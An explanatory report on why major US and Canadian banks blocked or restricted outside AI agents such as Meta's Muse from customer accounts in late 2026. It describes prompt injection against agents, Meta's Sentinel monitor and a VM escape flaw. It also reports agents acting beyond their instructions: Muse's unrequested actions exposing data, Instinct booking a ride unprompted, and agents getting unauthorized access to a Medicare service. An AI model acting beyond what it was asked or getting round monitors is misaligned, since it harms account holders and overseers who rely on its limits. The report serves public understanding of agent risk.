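# Why US and Canadian banks blocked outside AI agents from customer accounts in October 2026

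## How does an AI agent get into a bank account?

In October 2026, several of the largest US banks began keeping other companies' AI agents out of their customers' accounts. Morgan Stanley blocked the agents, while JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citi restricted them, according to Madison Mills's Axios report *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (2026). Royal Bank of Canada and other large Canadian banks followed at the end of the month. People familiar with the cases told Mills that the customer had usually given the agent permission, along with a username and password. Most banks forbid this even when the customer agrees, because their rules require humans to log in to their own accounts.

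A personal AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for one person, such as filling in forms, buying things or paying bills. If a company other than the bank supplies it, the bank considers it an outside agent, or third-party agent. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, released an agent called Muse in September 2026, a few weeks before the banks acted. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse differs from a chatbot because it "doesn't just answer questions" but keeps working after the customer closes the app, and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval. *Who Does the Agent Work For?*, by the former Visa executive Bob Hedges, describes an earlier agent, OpenAI's Operator, which from January 2025 could turn a photograph of a grocery list into a finished order from the delivery service Instacart.

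Suppose a customer types "pay my electricity bill". A chatbot replies with instructions, and the customer still has to make the payment. With a standing order, the bank pays a fixed sum to the same payee on set dates, regardless of the amount due. An agent has to find the bill, read the amount and due date, choose a way to pay and work through the steps, perhaps on web pages it has never handled before. Agents are attractive because of this flexibility, but it also means that nobody can specify in advance exactly what an agent will click.

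To finish the job, the agent needs a way to reach the customer's money. It can log in to the bank as the customer, use a data link that the bank has approved, or pay by card without entering the account.

### Logging in as the customer

Credential sharing means giving a person or program your bank username and password so that it can log in as you. An AI agent logs in through a web browser, which usually runs on a computer in the agent maker's data center. To pay an electricity bill, the agent opens the bank's website, logs in, finds the bill-payment screen, selects the utility from the list of payees, enters the amount and submits the payment.

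For ChatGPT this is a recent ability. When OpenAI first released the "cloud browser" that ChatGPT uses for such errands, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* warned that a task would stop at any page that required a sign-in or a payment. That changed on August 25, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). Now the agent pauses at the login page and shows it to the customer, who types in the username and password and, if the site wants one, a security code. Then the agent carries on. OpenAI says that the model never sees the password and that the company does not store it. Muse works a little differently, since it can keep a password in secure storage and use it again, but Meta likewise says that the agent cannot see it. Customers are not always so careful with other products. 1Password's *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*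 describes people typing passwords straight into agent apps to stop a task from stalling, which may expose them to the model. (1Password sells a password manager, so it has an interest in the point.)

Keeping the password from the model does not fully protect the account. After a login, a website leaves a cookie in the browser, a small file that lets the site recognize the same browser on the next visit. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that this cookie now sits on a computer at OpenAI, and that anyone who holds such a cookie can enter the account without the password or the security code. The session may last into later tasks, which is convenient, but it also means that a customer who signed in once to pay one bill may have left the account accessible for some time afterwards.

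The security code is part of multi-factor authentication, which requires the customer to give a second proof of identity on top of the password, most often a one-time code that the bank sends by text message or email. This assumes that only the customer can read those messages, but a personal agent is useful largely because it can read them too. Akoya's *Your customers' AI agents are coming* (2026) warns that an agent with access to a customer's email or texts may complete this step by itself. OpenAI already offered such access five days before ChatGPT could work on signed-in sites, when it released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and search text messages on a Mac. In OpenAI's own procedure the customer types the code, so the danger comes from permissions that the customer grants one at a time and that together allow more than any one of them suggests.

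Once logged in, the agent can do whatever the customer can do. Two kinds of access matter throughout the dispute. Read-only access is permission to see balances and transactions but not to move money or change settings. Transactional access is permission to start payments or transfers, or to place trades. A password gives both because the bank built its website for the account holder, and the login page checks the visitor's identity but not the purpose of the visit. Bank of America's *Third Party App/Service Data Sharing* tells customers that a third party with their login has the same access to their information as they do, and that they usually cannot choose how much of it to share. *Privacy and Security*, from the Canadian bank TD, refers to handing over "the digital keys to your account".

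An agent that logs in to pay a $140 electricity bill can also send $1,400 to somebody else while the session lasts, unless the bank requires a new code for that step. The limits on what the agent does come mostly from its maker's design. OpenAI says that ChatGPT always asks for confirmation before a payment, and Meta says that Muse checks with the customer before a purchase. These safeguards may be good, but they operate on the agent's side, and the bank can't inspect them or switch them on.

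When an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank sees a correct login and then a series of page requests. ChatGPT's cloud browser attaches a cryptographic signature to every request, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains, so a bank that checks for the signature can recognize ChatGPT and admit or block it. Akoya, which sells banks the alternative to password logins, calls an agent's visit indistinguishable from a human's, which is too strong as a general claim. An agent whose maker doesn't sign its requests is harder to spot, though. A signature also identifies only the product, not what the customer asked it to do, which bank executives told Mills they struggle to establish.

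Revoking an agent's access is awkward. The bank has no list of the programs to which a customer has given a password, so it can't let the customer remove just one. Bank of America advises changing the password, which also locks out every other program that uses it. To end a saved session in ChatGPT, the customer also has to clear the cloud browser's data for the site in ChatGPT's settings, according to Notebookcheck.

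### How budgeting apps led banks to build connectors

Outside software had access to bank accounts long before AI agents did. From the early 2000s, budgeting apps and the data companies that served them collected account information by screen scraping, which meant logging in with a customer's credentials and reading data off the web pages meant for the customer. Under the older method used by Simplifi, a budgeting app from the personal-finance software company Quicken, the customer typed a bank password into the app, which stored it in encrypted form, logged in to the bank every night and downloaded the day's transactions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, estimated in *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) that by 2022 at least 100 million consumers had let a third party into their account data, and that third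 parties accessed or tried to access accounts at least 50 billion times that year. Banks disliked the spread of their customers' passwords, and scrapers often took more data than they needed. By 2024 the CFPB found nearly universal agreement that something safer should replace scraping. The change was slow because each bank had to decide to build the replacement and then agree terms with the companies that would use it. JPMorgan Chase began work with apps in 2016, and it needed years of negotiation and more than two years of phasing out the old method before it told American Banker that every data request from a third-party app now came through its own channel.

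That channel is an example of an authorized connector, a data link approved by the bank that lets a customer give a named company access without sharing a password. This kind of link is called an API (application programming interface), and it lets two computer systems exchange data directly instead of through web pages. J.P. Morgan tells its customers that they start in the outside company's app, which opens a bank window where they sign in, so only the bank receives the password. The bank then explains what kind of data it will share and lets the customer choose which accounts to include. After that, the bank issues a token, a digital key that works only for this connection. In Quicken's version, a data company stores the token on Quicken's behalf, nobody stores the password, and the customer can cancel the token at any time.

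AI products already use links of this kind. In May 2026, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users connect their accounts at more than 12,000 institutions through Plaid, a company that maintains links between banks and apps. Quartz (2026) reported that the access was read-only. First Internet Bank has built its own connection for ChatGPT and for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The bank says an agent can use this connection to read approved data without the customer's banking password.

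With this kind of access, ChatGPT can see that the electricity bill is coming, what the customer paid last month and whether the checking account will cover it. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, the feature cannot move money, pay bills, change account settings, make trades, or open or close accounts. After reading the reminder, the customer pays the bill in the bank's own app.

Some connectors can move money as well as read account data. Direct Connect, one of Quicken's older methods, lets customers pay bills and transfer money from within Quicken at banks that support it. Quicken notes that because the service moves real money, banks typically ask customers to call before they turn it on, and may charge a monthly fee. An agent could use a similar link to pay the electricity company, and the bank would recognize that the instruction came from the agent. The industry is still working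 out the standards that will determine whether banks open such links to AI agents, and under what limits. For now, Mills reports, most banks have allowed read-only access or are moving toward it.

With a connector, the bank knows more than it does with a password login: which company is asking, which data the customer agreed to share, when the customer agreed and when that consent expires. Akoya emphasizes this record and has a commercial interest in doing so, but J.P. Morgan's description of its own system matches Akoya's account. Customers can also withdraw consent easily. At J.P. Morgan, they open a page called "Linked apps and websites" and remove one company without affecting the others. This stops new data from flowing, but a customer who wants the company to delete data it has already copied has to ask it to. OpenAI promises to delete synced account data within 30 days of a disconnection,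 but anything the customer discussed in a chat stays in the chat history until the customer deletes it.

A customer who connects through an intermediary does not always log in on a page hosted by the bank. In its troubleshooting advice for Finances in ChatGPT, OpenAI tells users whose password fails that Plaid may treat usernames and passwords as case-sensitive even where the bank does not. This suggests that at some institutions the customer still types the bank login into Plaid's form. The two arrangements can look much alike to the customer, who can tell them apart by checking who hosts the login page.

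### Paying without entering the account

An agent can also pay a bill without visiting the bank's website. For example, it can pay an electricity bill on the utility's site with a card or a digital wallet.

Muse does this through Link, a wallet run by the payments company Stripe. At the million or more businesses that accept Link, the agent checks out with whatever payment method the customer has saved there. Elsewhere, according to Stripe, Link issues a single-use virtual card number that works only for the approved purchase. Either way, the customer first approves the total in the chat, and the agent never sees the underlying card details. OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, after the banks had acted. *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes, describes a similar substitute for the card number, with a fingerprint or face scan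 to approve each purchase. OpenAI first offered the wallet only to adult US Pro subscribers and cautioned that some websites may not support purchases by agents.

To pay the electricity bill, the agent opens the utility's payment page, enters the account number from the bill, and asks the customer to approve $140. The bank that issued the card sees a card payment to an electricity company, much like any other online payment. It can approve or decline the charge, but it has no login to examine. The agent can make that one payment but cannot see the balance, add a payee or transfer savings. If the card number is single-use, a thief cannot use it after the agent has paid with it. The customer can end the arrangement by disconnecting the wallet from the agent or removing the card from the wallet, without changing the bank password.

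An agent paying with a single-use card cannot see whether the checking account will cover the card bill at the end of the month unless the customer has also connected that account for reading. A customer who set up both the card and a read-only connector would get nearly everything that a password login offers for this errand. The agent still could not do things that a card cannot, such as moving savings to another account, selling shares, or paying a landlord who only takes bank transfers.

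## What is Meta's Muse, and what can it do with money?

Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026, for people aged 18 and over (Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Customers message it in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. The basic version is free, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said "the vast majority of users" should be able to do what they need without paying (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). Heavier users can choose between two monthly plans, Power at $20 and Maximum at $100 (TechRepublic, *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*).

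Meta modeled Muse on OpenClaw, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. OpenClaw is an open-source agent, so anyone can download its code and change it. One Meta employee, Summer Yue, wrote on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. Meta promised that Muse would require no technical experience and would have protections that no other agent had. The ease of use mattered to banks at least as much as the protections, because it meant that ordinary account holders, not just hobbyists, would soon have an agent.

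Some of Muse's money tasks involve no payment. It can negotiate a lower bill with a company, help get a better price for a used car, or build a spending tracker. The tracker needs transaction records, though, and the most complete ones are usually at the bank.

### A separate computer for each customer

At launch, Muse ran on Muse Spark, an AI model that works out the steps of a task and decides what to do next. Meta had released version 1.3 of the model six days earlier, and Wang said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) that many of its improvements would help with personal agents. In October, Meta added a stronger family of models, Muse Wonder. These models help agents remember details and work through complex tasks, according to Pogorelec's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026).

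The model works in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software that shares hardware with others but behaves like a separate machine. Each customer gets one in Meta's cloud, with its own browser, files and command line, and can watch the browser as Muse uses it.

Meta divides this machine into two isolated areas, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) by Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at the company. In one area, the agent opens web pages, reads email and runs programs, including some it has written itself. Any of that material could contain a prompt injection, which is text hidden in a page or message that an AI agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. Meta therefore assumes that the agent may be under attack at any moment, and keeps the customer's passwords and the safety systems in the other area, where the agent cannot reach them. The agent works with surrogate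 tokens in place of the real credentials, according to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet.

This arrangement protects the password better than the account. An attacker who tricks Muse cannot make it reveal a password it has never seen. But Muse can still use the password to enter the account, so the attacker could get it to do something there that the customer never wanted.

To address that danger, Meta runs a second agent, Sentinel, on the same machine as Muse but separately from it. Sentinel checks every action Muse proposes that would reach the internet, and allows it, blocks it or asks the customer. According to Sheasha, Muse cannot override the decision. Other models check the main model's inputs and outputs for prompt injections, among other things.

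Sheasha acknowledges that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", and says the aim is to make them rarer and less damaging. On launch day, Meta opened a program that pays outsiders up to $300,000 for reporting a flaw, and up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that works against a single user, so it evidently considers such attacks possible.

Shortly before the launch, Meta hurried to fix a flaw that could have let a Muse user break out of the virtual machine and into sensitive internal Meta databases, as Koebler reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (2026). In November, actions Muse took without being asked led Meta employees to worry that it was mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026).

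### What needs the customer's approval

Muse asks the user before it takes what Meta calls sensitive actions. Meta's examples are sending an email and making a purchase. A transfer out of a bank account presumably counts too, although Meta's announcement does not mention banks.

Customers can give Muse permission in advance, which lets it carry out lower-risk tasks within that permission without further approval. According to Axios, they can allow reading but not writing, so that Muse may read email but not send it, and they can limit a permission to one task, service or transaction, or to a period of time. Someone who asked Muse to report a checking balance every morning would probably need to approve this only once, while a payment from the same account should bring up a new request.

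Meta's executives told Axios that Meta doesn't ask for approval more often because people who have to approve every small step may start approving requests by reflex, and approval would then protect nobody. This is a real problem, and Meta's compromise seems sensible, but it lets Meta decide which actions are sensitive, and a bank might decide differently. For example, a bank might count adding a new payee as sensitive because, although it moves no money, it often comes just before a fraudulent transfer.

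Customers can also see a full record of what Muse has done and what it plans to do, which would help them work out how a mistaken payment happened. But the record belongs to the customer and Meta, and the bank can't see it unless one of them shares it.

### Buying with Link and logging in with a password

One of the two ways Muse can spend a customer's money is by making purchases through Link, the Stripe wallet that can produce a card number for a single approved purchase. Meta says Muse was the first agent covered by Link's purchase protections, which apply to lost or damaged items and price drops, and include free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. At launch, Meta also promised support for a second wallet, Shop Pay.

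Muse can also log in to websites as the customer with stored passwords, including those the customer types into Muse's browser. Meta announced that support for the password manager 1Password was "coming soon", so that Muse could use logins people already had. A customer who connects a password manager to save typing on a supermarket's website could well have their bank password in the same vault. Meta did not say in the announcement whether customers would be able to share some of these logins and withhold others.

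The banks cared about the password and not much about the wallet because the wallet limits how much a customer can lose. Suppose Muse misunderstands a request for running shoes and orders the wrong pair for $200. The customer has approved the total, the card number works only for that purchase, and there may be a return guarantee. The customer loses $200 at most. Stripe and the card's issuer enforce the limit, so it holds even if Muse malfunctions or an attacker takes control of it.

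If Muse misunderstands a request while logged in to a bank, the customer could lose as much money as the bank lets them move online. Unless the bank asks for another security code, Sentinel is the only safeguard that keeps Muse to the customer's instruction.

According to Barmann's *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (2026), banks worried that customers would come back to them after an unauthorized purchase or a transfer between accounts made without their direct knowledge. This concern extends to card purchases, but card issuers have long experience with disputed charges, and Barmann mentions no bank that refused to let agents pay by card. The measures he describes are new terms of service against AI agents and reminders to customers never to share their login.

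Meta also has connectors that need no bank password. Sheasha says Meta worked closely with the company behind each service it supplied a connector for at launch, such as email. Muse can build more connectors itself where a service offers a suitable data link. When Muse logs in to a website with a saved password, it doesn't need the cooperation of the site's owner, who may learn of the visit only afterwards, if ever.

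Muse doesn't always use the data links that services build for AI agents. Tom Loosemore runs a small website that tells British households when their trash will be collected, and he built two data links alongside it, one of them especially for AI agents. In a test he described in *Does Meta’s Muse AI Agent try to pretend it’s human?* (2026), a friend asked Muse for a collection date, and Muse used neither link and clicked through the website as a person would. A single request on a hobby project is weak evidence of how Muse behaves in general, but it suggests that a bank that built a connector could not rely on agents to find it.

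### How many people used it

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent by October 21. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that Zuckerberg said a quarter of them (about 2.5 million) used Muse daily. Shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase was more than $200. Zuckerberg also said Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week because people were buying more than either company had expected, but he did not say how much the limits rose.

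Meta reported these numbers itself, to investors, and setting up a free agent takes little commitment. Still, an average purchase of over $200 shows that many people trusted Muse with sums they would miss. Zuckerberg did not say how many people had given it access to a bank account.

The best evidence on that comes from Charles Schwab, a large US brokerage. Its chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily count of how often the firm has had to block an agent. Barmann quotes him as saying "It's not many," and that he thinks people aren't using agents that way in their financial lives. Schwab is only one firm, and the count leaves out any agents it failed to recognize, but Wurster's account fits with Zuckerberg's. In Muse's first weeks, people used it mainly for shopping, and the firms that blocked agents did so mostly because of what they expected customers to do next.

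Meta's plans for making money from Muse also point toward shopping. Muse carried no advertising at launch. On the October call, Zuckerberg said Meta would charge businesses a fee when Muse helped them complete a sale. Under this plan, Meta would earn nothing directly from logging in to a customer's checking account, though doing so could make Muse more useful and keep people using it.

Meta also seems open to alternatives to password logins. It is developing a standard called the Personal Agent Protocol with partners including Walmart and Shopify, which provides software for online shops. Under the standard, a customer's agent would deal directly with a business's agent. Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told the same analysts that she expects agents to stop "attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human". She also expects uneven adoption, since some businesses will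 not want to give up their direct relationship with customers. Banks would also worry about losing that relationship.

Another planned change could make disputes harder to settle. Meta said in September that it would introduce Muse Confidential VM later in the year, a version of Muse that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the customer holds. This would be good for privacy, but if a customer complained that Muse had moved money without permission, Meta could not look inside the machine to check. The bank would depend on whatever records the customer chose to hand over.

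### The other agents in the dispute

Muse received most of the attention, but the banks' rules apply to a whole class of products. Barmann names Microsoft Copilot alongside Muse as an assistant that might pay bills for its owner, but doesn't report that any bank had found Copilot in an account. Instinct is another agent named in the dispute. OpenAI's ChatGPT can also work on signed-in websites, but OpenAI doesn't store the password, so the customer has to log in again when a session expires, while Muse can reuse the password it has stored.

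## What did the US banks block in October 2026?

JPMorgan Chase announced its policy first, on October 13, 2026. On a call with investors about third-quarter results, chief executive Jamie Dimon said the bank would not let in "just any outside agent" because the risk to clients and to the bank was too high, according to Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026). He warned that rogue agents could number in the thousands, as Albu reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026). JPMorgan was building its own tools to protect customers and would block outside agents until those tools were ready.

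The word "rogue" has caused some confusion, and the executives' use of it is weak evidence that agents had misbehaved. In writing about AI, it usually describes an agent that acts against its user's wishes or enters systems without permission, and Hong links Dimon's remark to recent incidents in which agents gained unauthorized access to a public Medicare statistics service. But when Richard Wurster, the chief executive of Charles Schwab, spoke of "rogue agents" two weeks later, he meant agents that log in on a client's behalf without Schwab's approval. In that sense, an agent is rogue even if the client gave it the password and it does exactly what the client asked.

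A JPMorgan spokesperson described the policy more exactly to Hong, saying that when the bank detects an outside agent trying to get into an account with a customer's credentials, "we do not allow it". The bank does support customer-authorized data sharing through open banking providers, the companies that carry data between banks and apps. In a separate statement to CNBC, the bank limited the block to agents acting for retail customers, as Cohen notes in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (2026). It is unclear from that statement what JPMorgan does when a business client uses an agent.

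Jeremy Barnum, the chief financial officer, was more cautious on the October 13 call. He said JPMorgan blocks "some" of the credential-sharing services that let agents move money, and called this method of access insecure, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). He may have meant only that the bank can't catch them all, since the spokesperson's statement also applies only to agents that the bank detects. Or he may have meant that JPMorgan still tolerated a few such services, which neither statement rules out. The two executives also said that customers could be liable if an agent using their credentials did something they didn't want, and that the bank was working on a safer way to support agents.

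JPMorgan was in a dispute with Plaid over outside access in 2025, and PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes the agent policy as a repeat of it. JPMorgan had found that only 13% of the data requests reaching its systems came from customers making transactions, and the dispute ended with an agreement to charge for access to the data. In both cases, the bank wanted outside companies to use a channel it controls. But Plaid only requested data, while an agent with a password can also make payments, so the agent poses a greater risk to the bank.

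### Bank of America, Citi and Schwab in the same week

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC on October 14 that the bank felt strongly that a person should take part and give authorization before money leaves an account, according to 凤凰网's *美银、花旗出手，限制AI Agent* (2026), a Chinese report on the restrictions. He didn't want customers to tell the bank that an agent had moved their money and they didn't know why or where it had gone. According to Albu, the bank would keep limiting agents while it worked out with the companies that make them who should pay when a payment goes wrong.

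Moynihan's condition alone would not exclude Muse, which asks for approval before a purchase. But the customer gives that approval in Meta's app, so the bank would have to rely on Meta to confirm it.

The interview also doesn't make clear what Bank of America was doing. Albu and 凤凰网 both say Moynihan indicated that the bank was restricting agents, but neither gives a rule. *划清界限* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, describes a ban on agents moving money. A bank could enforce such a ban by refusing the login, or by letting the agent in and requiring the customer to confirm each transfer before it goes through. Customers would notice the difference at once, because Muse could still look up a balance with their password under the second arrangement.

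Citi does not allow third-party agents or assistants to log in to customer accounts or carry out transactions directly within its digital banking platforms, according to Albu, who draws on the *Financial Times*. Customers can still give certain open banking providers limited, read-only access to their account information. Citi said it did this to protect customers' accounts and information. As worded, the rule covers Citi's website and app, so it doesn't seem to apply to an agent that pays a shop with a Citi card.

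On October 15, Wurster told analysts that Schwab was blocking unauthorized agents that tried to log in for clients. "It is not a safe way for our clients to access Schwab," he said, according to Cohen. 金融界 reports that in a Bloomberg interview around the same time, he added that neither the firm nor the client can control an outside agent, and that nobody has settled who is responsible when one makes a mistake.

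Schwab had also begun a small trial of approved access for AI models. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) explains that traders in the trial can link one AI model to Schwab through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The firm that runs an MCP connection decides which functions to offer over it. If Schwab offers a function for reading balances but none for transfers, the model cannot make a transfer, even if a prompt injection causes it to try. Schwab also handles the sign-in itself. It planned to add more clients and AI models over the following months.

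Wurster summed up the approach as "We are allowing LLMs to connect, but we are controlling the experience." (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI models behind products such as ChatGPT and Muse.) He would not let them move money, which he considered too risky for the client and for Schwab. But he said some clients were already trading through LLMs and APIs, and that this was growing. Schwab's limit is therefore looser than read-only access. An agent that places a bad trade can lose a client money, but whatever is left stays in the client's account, whereas a transfer can move it out.

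### Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo and an email from Bank of America

Morgan Stanley's block became public on October 22. Mills, citing people familiar with the decision, reported that the bank had begun to keep third-party agents off its platforms. The bank's spokesperson said only that it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both accounts can be true, since the bank may have blocked agents as a precaution or may not regard agents invited in by customers as rogue. Morgan Stanley gave no public reason for the block, and Mills's report doesn't make clear whether clients can still give an agent read-only access.

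Mills also reported that some banks had seen agents apparently go beyond their users' instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to EconoTimes.

Wells Fargo is the least clear case. Mills lists it among the banks "racing to contain agent risks" but describes no policy. Some later summaries say it blocked agents, but the evidence does not establish this. News coverage in October left it unclear whether Muse would be able to log in to Wells Fargo accounts.

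On October 28, Wurster repeated Schwab's position at the firm's conference for financial advisers in Boston and was more explicit about the method, saying "we block that activity using technology." Schwab also looks after client assets for independent advisers, and it had joined Anthropic's Claude for Financial Advisors. Cohen reports that Schwab limits this connection to read-only access, so Claude can do less for advisers than AI models can do for the clients who trade through them.

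The same day, news came out that Bank of America had emailed customers a warning about passwords. The email was separate from Moynihan's interview, though some accounts confuse the two. The bank asked customers not to share their banking usernames or passwords with AI assistants and agents, according to *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026). *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* (Collins, 2026) also covered the warning. Customers who voluntarily give an agent access could be held responsible for what happens next, subject to applicable consumer protections.

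The last clause matters because a bank can't cancel a legal protection by email. Still, the warning suggests that Bank of America didn't expect to stop every agent at the login page, since customers would otherwise have had little need to hear about their liability for what an agent does in their accounts. JPMorgan gave similar advice through a Chase spokesperson, who told Mills that customers should not give anyone their usernames and passwords.

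### What each firm allowed

The table shows each firm's position as of October 2026. A technical block stops the agent from logging in. A change in terms alters the contract between bank and customer but doesn't block the agent, and advice neither alters the contract nor blocks the agent.

| Firm | Login by an agent with the customer's password | Read-only access through a connector | Transactional access | Stated reason | Kind of restriction |
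|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Refused when the bank detects it, though Barnum spoke of blocking "some" services | Yes, through open banking providers | No, for agents acting for retail customers | Risk to clients and the bank; password logins are insecure | Technical block, plus advice not to share passwords |
| Bank of America | Probably refused, but the bank's public wording is vague | Yes | Limited; the bank wants a person to authorize money leaving the account | Unsettled liability; customers unable to trace their money | Method unclear, plus advice by email |
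| Citi | Not allowed | Yes, limited, through certain open banking providers | Not allowed within its digital banking platforms | Protecting accounts and information | Stated policy; method unclear |
| Charles Schwab | Refused | Yes, through connections that Schwab controls | No moving of money; some clients trade through AI models and APIs | Unsafe; nobody at Schwab or on the client's side controls the agent; unclear liability | Technical block |
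| Morgan Stanley | Refused, according to Mills's sources | Unclear | Unclear | None given publicly | Technical block, according to Mills's sources |
| Wells Fargo | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None given publicly | Unclear |

The entries for Bank of America in the first two columns come from PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), which covers JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America and Schwab together. It reports that all four block agents that use a customer's login but still let authorized connectors read balances. This is more definite than anything Moynihan has said on the record. It may be right, but a summary of four firms can easily make one firm's policy sound as specific as another's.

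### Why agents could "view but not move money" and still get turned away

The October coverage seemed contradictory. Some reports said the banks were shutting agents out, while others said the banks let agents see accounts but not move money. The summary of one PYMNTS article describes outside agents as able to see customer accounts, but the article's first sentence describes a customer's agent being turned away.

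Both descriptions are accurate, but they refer to different ways of accessing an account. "View but not move money" mostly describes authorized connectors, while the banks blocked agents that used a customer's password.

A Chase customer who uses Muse might want to know whether their checking account can cover a $140 electricity bill. If the customer gives Muse the Chase password, JPMorgan will refuse the login if it detects an agent, even if Muse would only read the balance. But Meta also built a finance feature into Muse that uses Plaid's connections. Hong reports that customers can use it to share balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information. Since JPMorgan supports sharing through open banking providers, Muse should be able to get the balance this way. Muse still can't pay the bill from the checking account, so the customer has to pay it in the Chase app or let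 Muse pay the electricity company by card.

The banks treated the two routes differently because a password, unlike a connector, does not limit an agent to reading. To allow read-only access with a password, a bank would have to recognize each agent reliably and turn off payments for that visit. Any agent it missed would have full use of the account. Refusing the login has the same weakness, since the bank must recognize an agent to refuse it, but a refusal is easier to explain to customers and gives agent makers a reason to use the connector.

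The slogan also oversimplifies the banks' rules. Wurster's remarks show that at Schwab, "not move money" still leaves room for trading. Citi allows agents to read accounts only through certain providers, so a customer whose agent uses a different one may get no access. The slogan is misleading about Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo, because neither had publicly described a read-only route for agents. The general move toward read-only access that Mills describes doesn't establish what a particular bank allows.

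### New terms, and a question from California

Mills told CBS News for *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that customers who gave a login to an unvetted agent were already breaking their bank's terms of service. But a general ban on sharing passwords doesn't clearly settle who pays for an agent's mistake, and in October Mills found that banks were quickly rewriting their terms.

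By late November, Citi, PNC and Citizens had changed their contracts to make customers liable for what AI agents do with their accounts, according to *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026). PNC and Citizens are large regional banks that were not part of the October announcements. The source is a consultant's blog post, which is thin support for a claim about three banks' contracts, and their customers would do better to read the contracts themselves. There is better support for the broader point that banks are making customers liable. *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on December 8 that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting liability for losses to customers who let agents into their accounts.

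If an agent gets past a technical block unnoticed and sends $1,400 to the wrong person, new terms still let the bank argue that the customer is responsible for the loss. The terms may prevent some losses by leading customers who read them not to use an agent, but otherwise they only determine who bears the loss. This makes them harder to defend as a security measure than a technical block.

Albu reports that federal regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, and that officials thought the law might need to be clearer about how a customer authorizes an autonomous system to make transactions and who is liable if something goes wrong. Wall Street executives had contacted the Federal Reserve about the rapid rise in consumers using agents for financial transactions. The Fed declined to comment.

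The changes after October therefore mostly made the restrictions firmer. When the firms allowed agents access, they did so through their own connections, as in Schwab's trial. None of the six firms in the table is known to have resumed accepting agents that log in with a password.

### How Meta, other agent makers and customers responded

Meta did not argue with the banks in public, and it declined to comment when Hong asked whether Muse could still help people with their finances if more banks shut agents out. It pointed instead to the Personal Agent Protocol, which it calls "Poppy". The protocol is meant to make clear to a company when an agent is acting for one of its customers. Meta's partners on it include Sierra, which makes AI for customer service. Sierra says the protocol covers how an agent identifies itself, gets the customer's permission and works with the company, on tasks from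 buying a sweater to applying for a mortgage.

This was a shrewd answer because it addresses one of the banks' better complaints, that they can't tell which agent is connecting or whether the customer sent it. But it only helps if the bank adopts the protocol and the agent identifies itself honestly. It also doesn't settle who pays for a mistaken transfer, which was a large part of what Moynihan and Wurster objected to.

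In September, before any of the banks spoke up, Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its marketplace, saying the agent appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. This is compatible with Meta's assurance that the agent can't see stored passwords, because Meta could store passwords where the agent can't see them. According to 金融界, Delta Air Lines also stopped letting customers book flights through agents, and Yelp opened its site only to agent providers that paid. These cases make the banks' decision look less peculiar to banking. They also suggest that businesses had several reasons for limiting agents, since Yelp's policy charges for access but does little to make anyone safer.

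Cohen names Instinct and OpenAI's Dots alongside Muse as agents moving into consumer finance, but doesn't quote the makers of Instinct or Dots on the blocks. Josh Brown, who runs the advisory firm Ritholtz Wealth Management, wrote with delight in September that Instinct had booked him an Uber for an upcoming flight without being told to, choosing a time and type of car that suited him. A bank might find the story less reassuring, because Moynihan was worried about agents taking the initiative in this way with a customer's checking account.

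Customers' reactions are harder to measure. 金融界 reports that some American Muse users learned of the restrictions when financial firms blocked their agents. Wurster, who stands to benefit if demand is low, told the advisers in Boston that few clients seemed interested in using agents this way, much as he had told analysts two weeks earlier.

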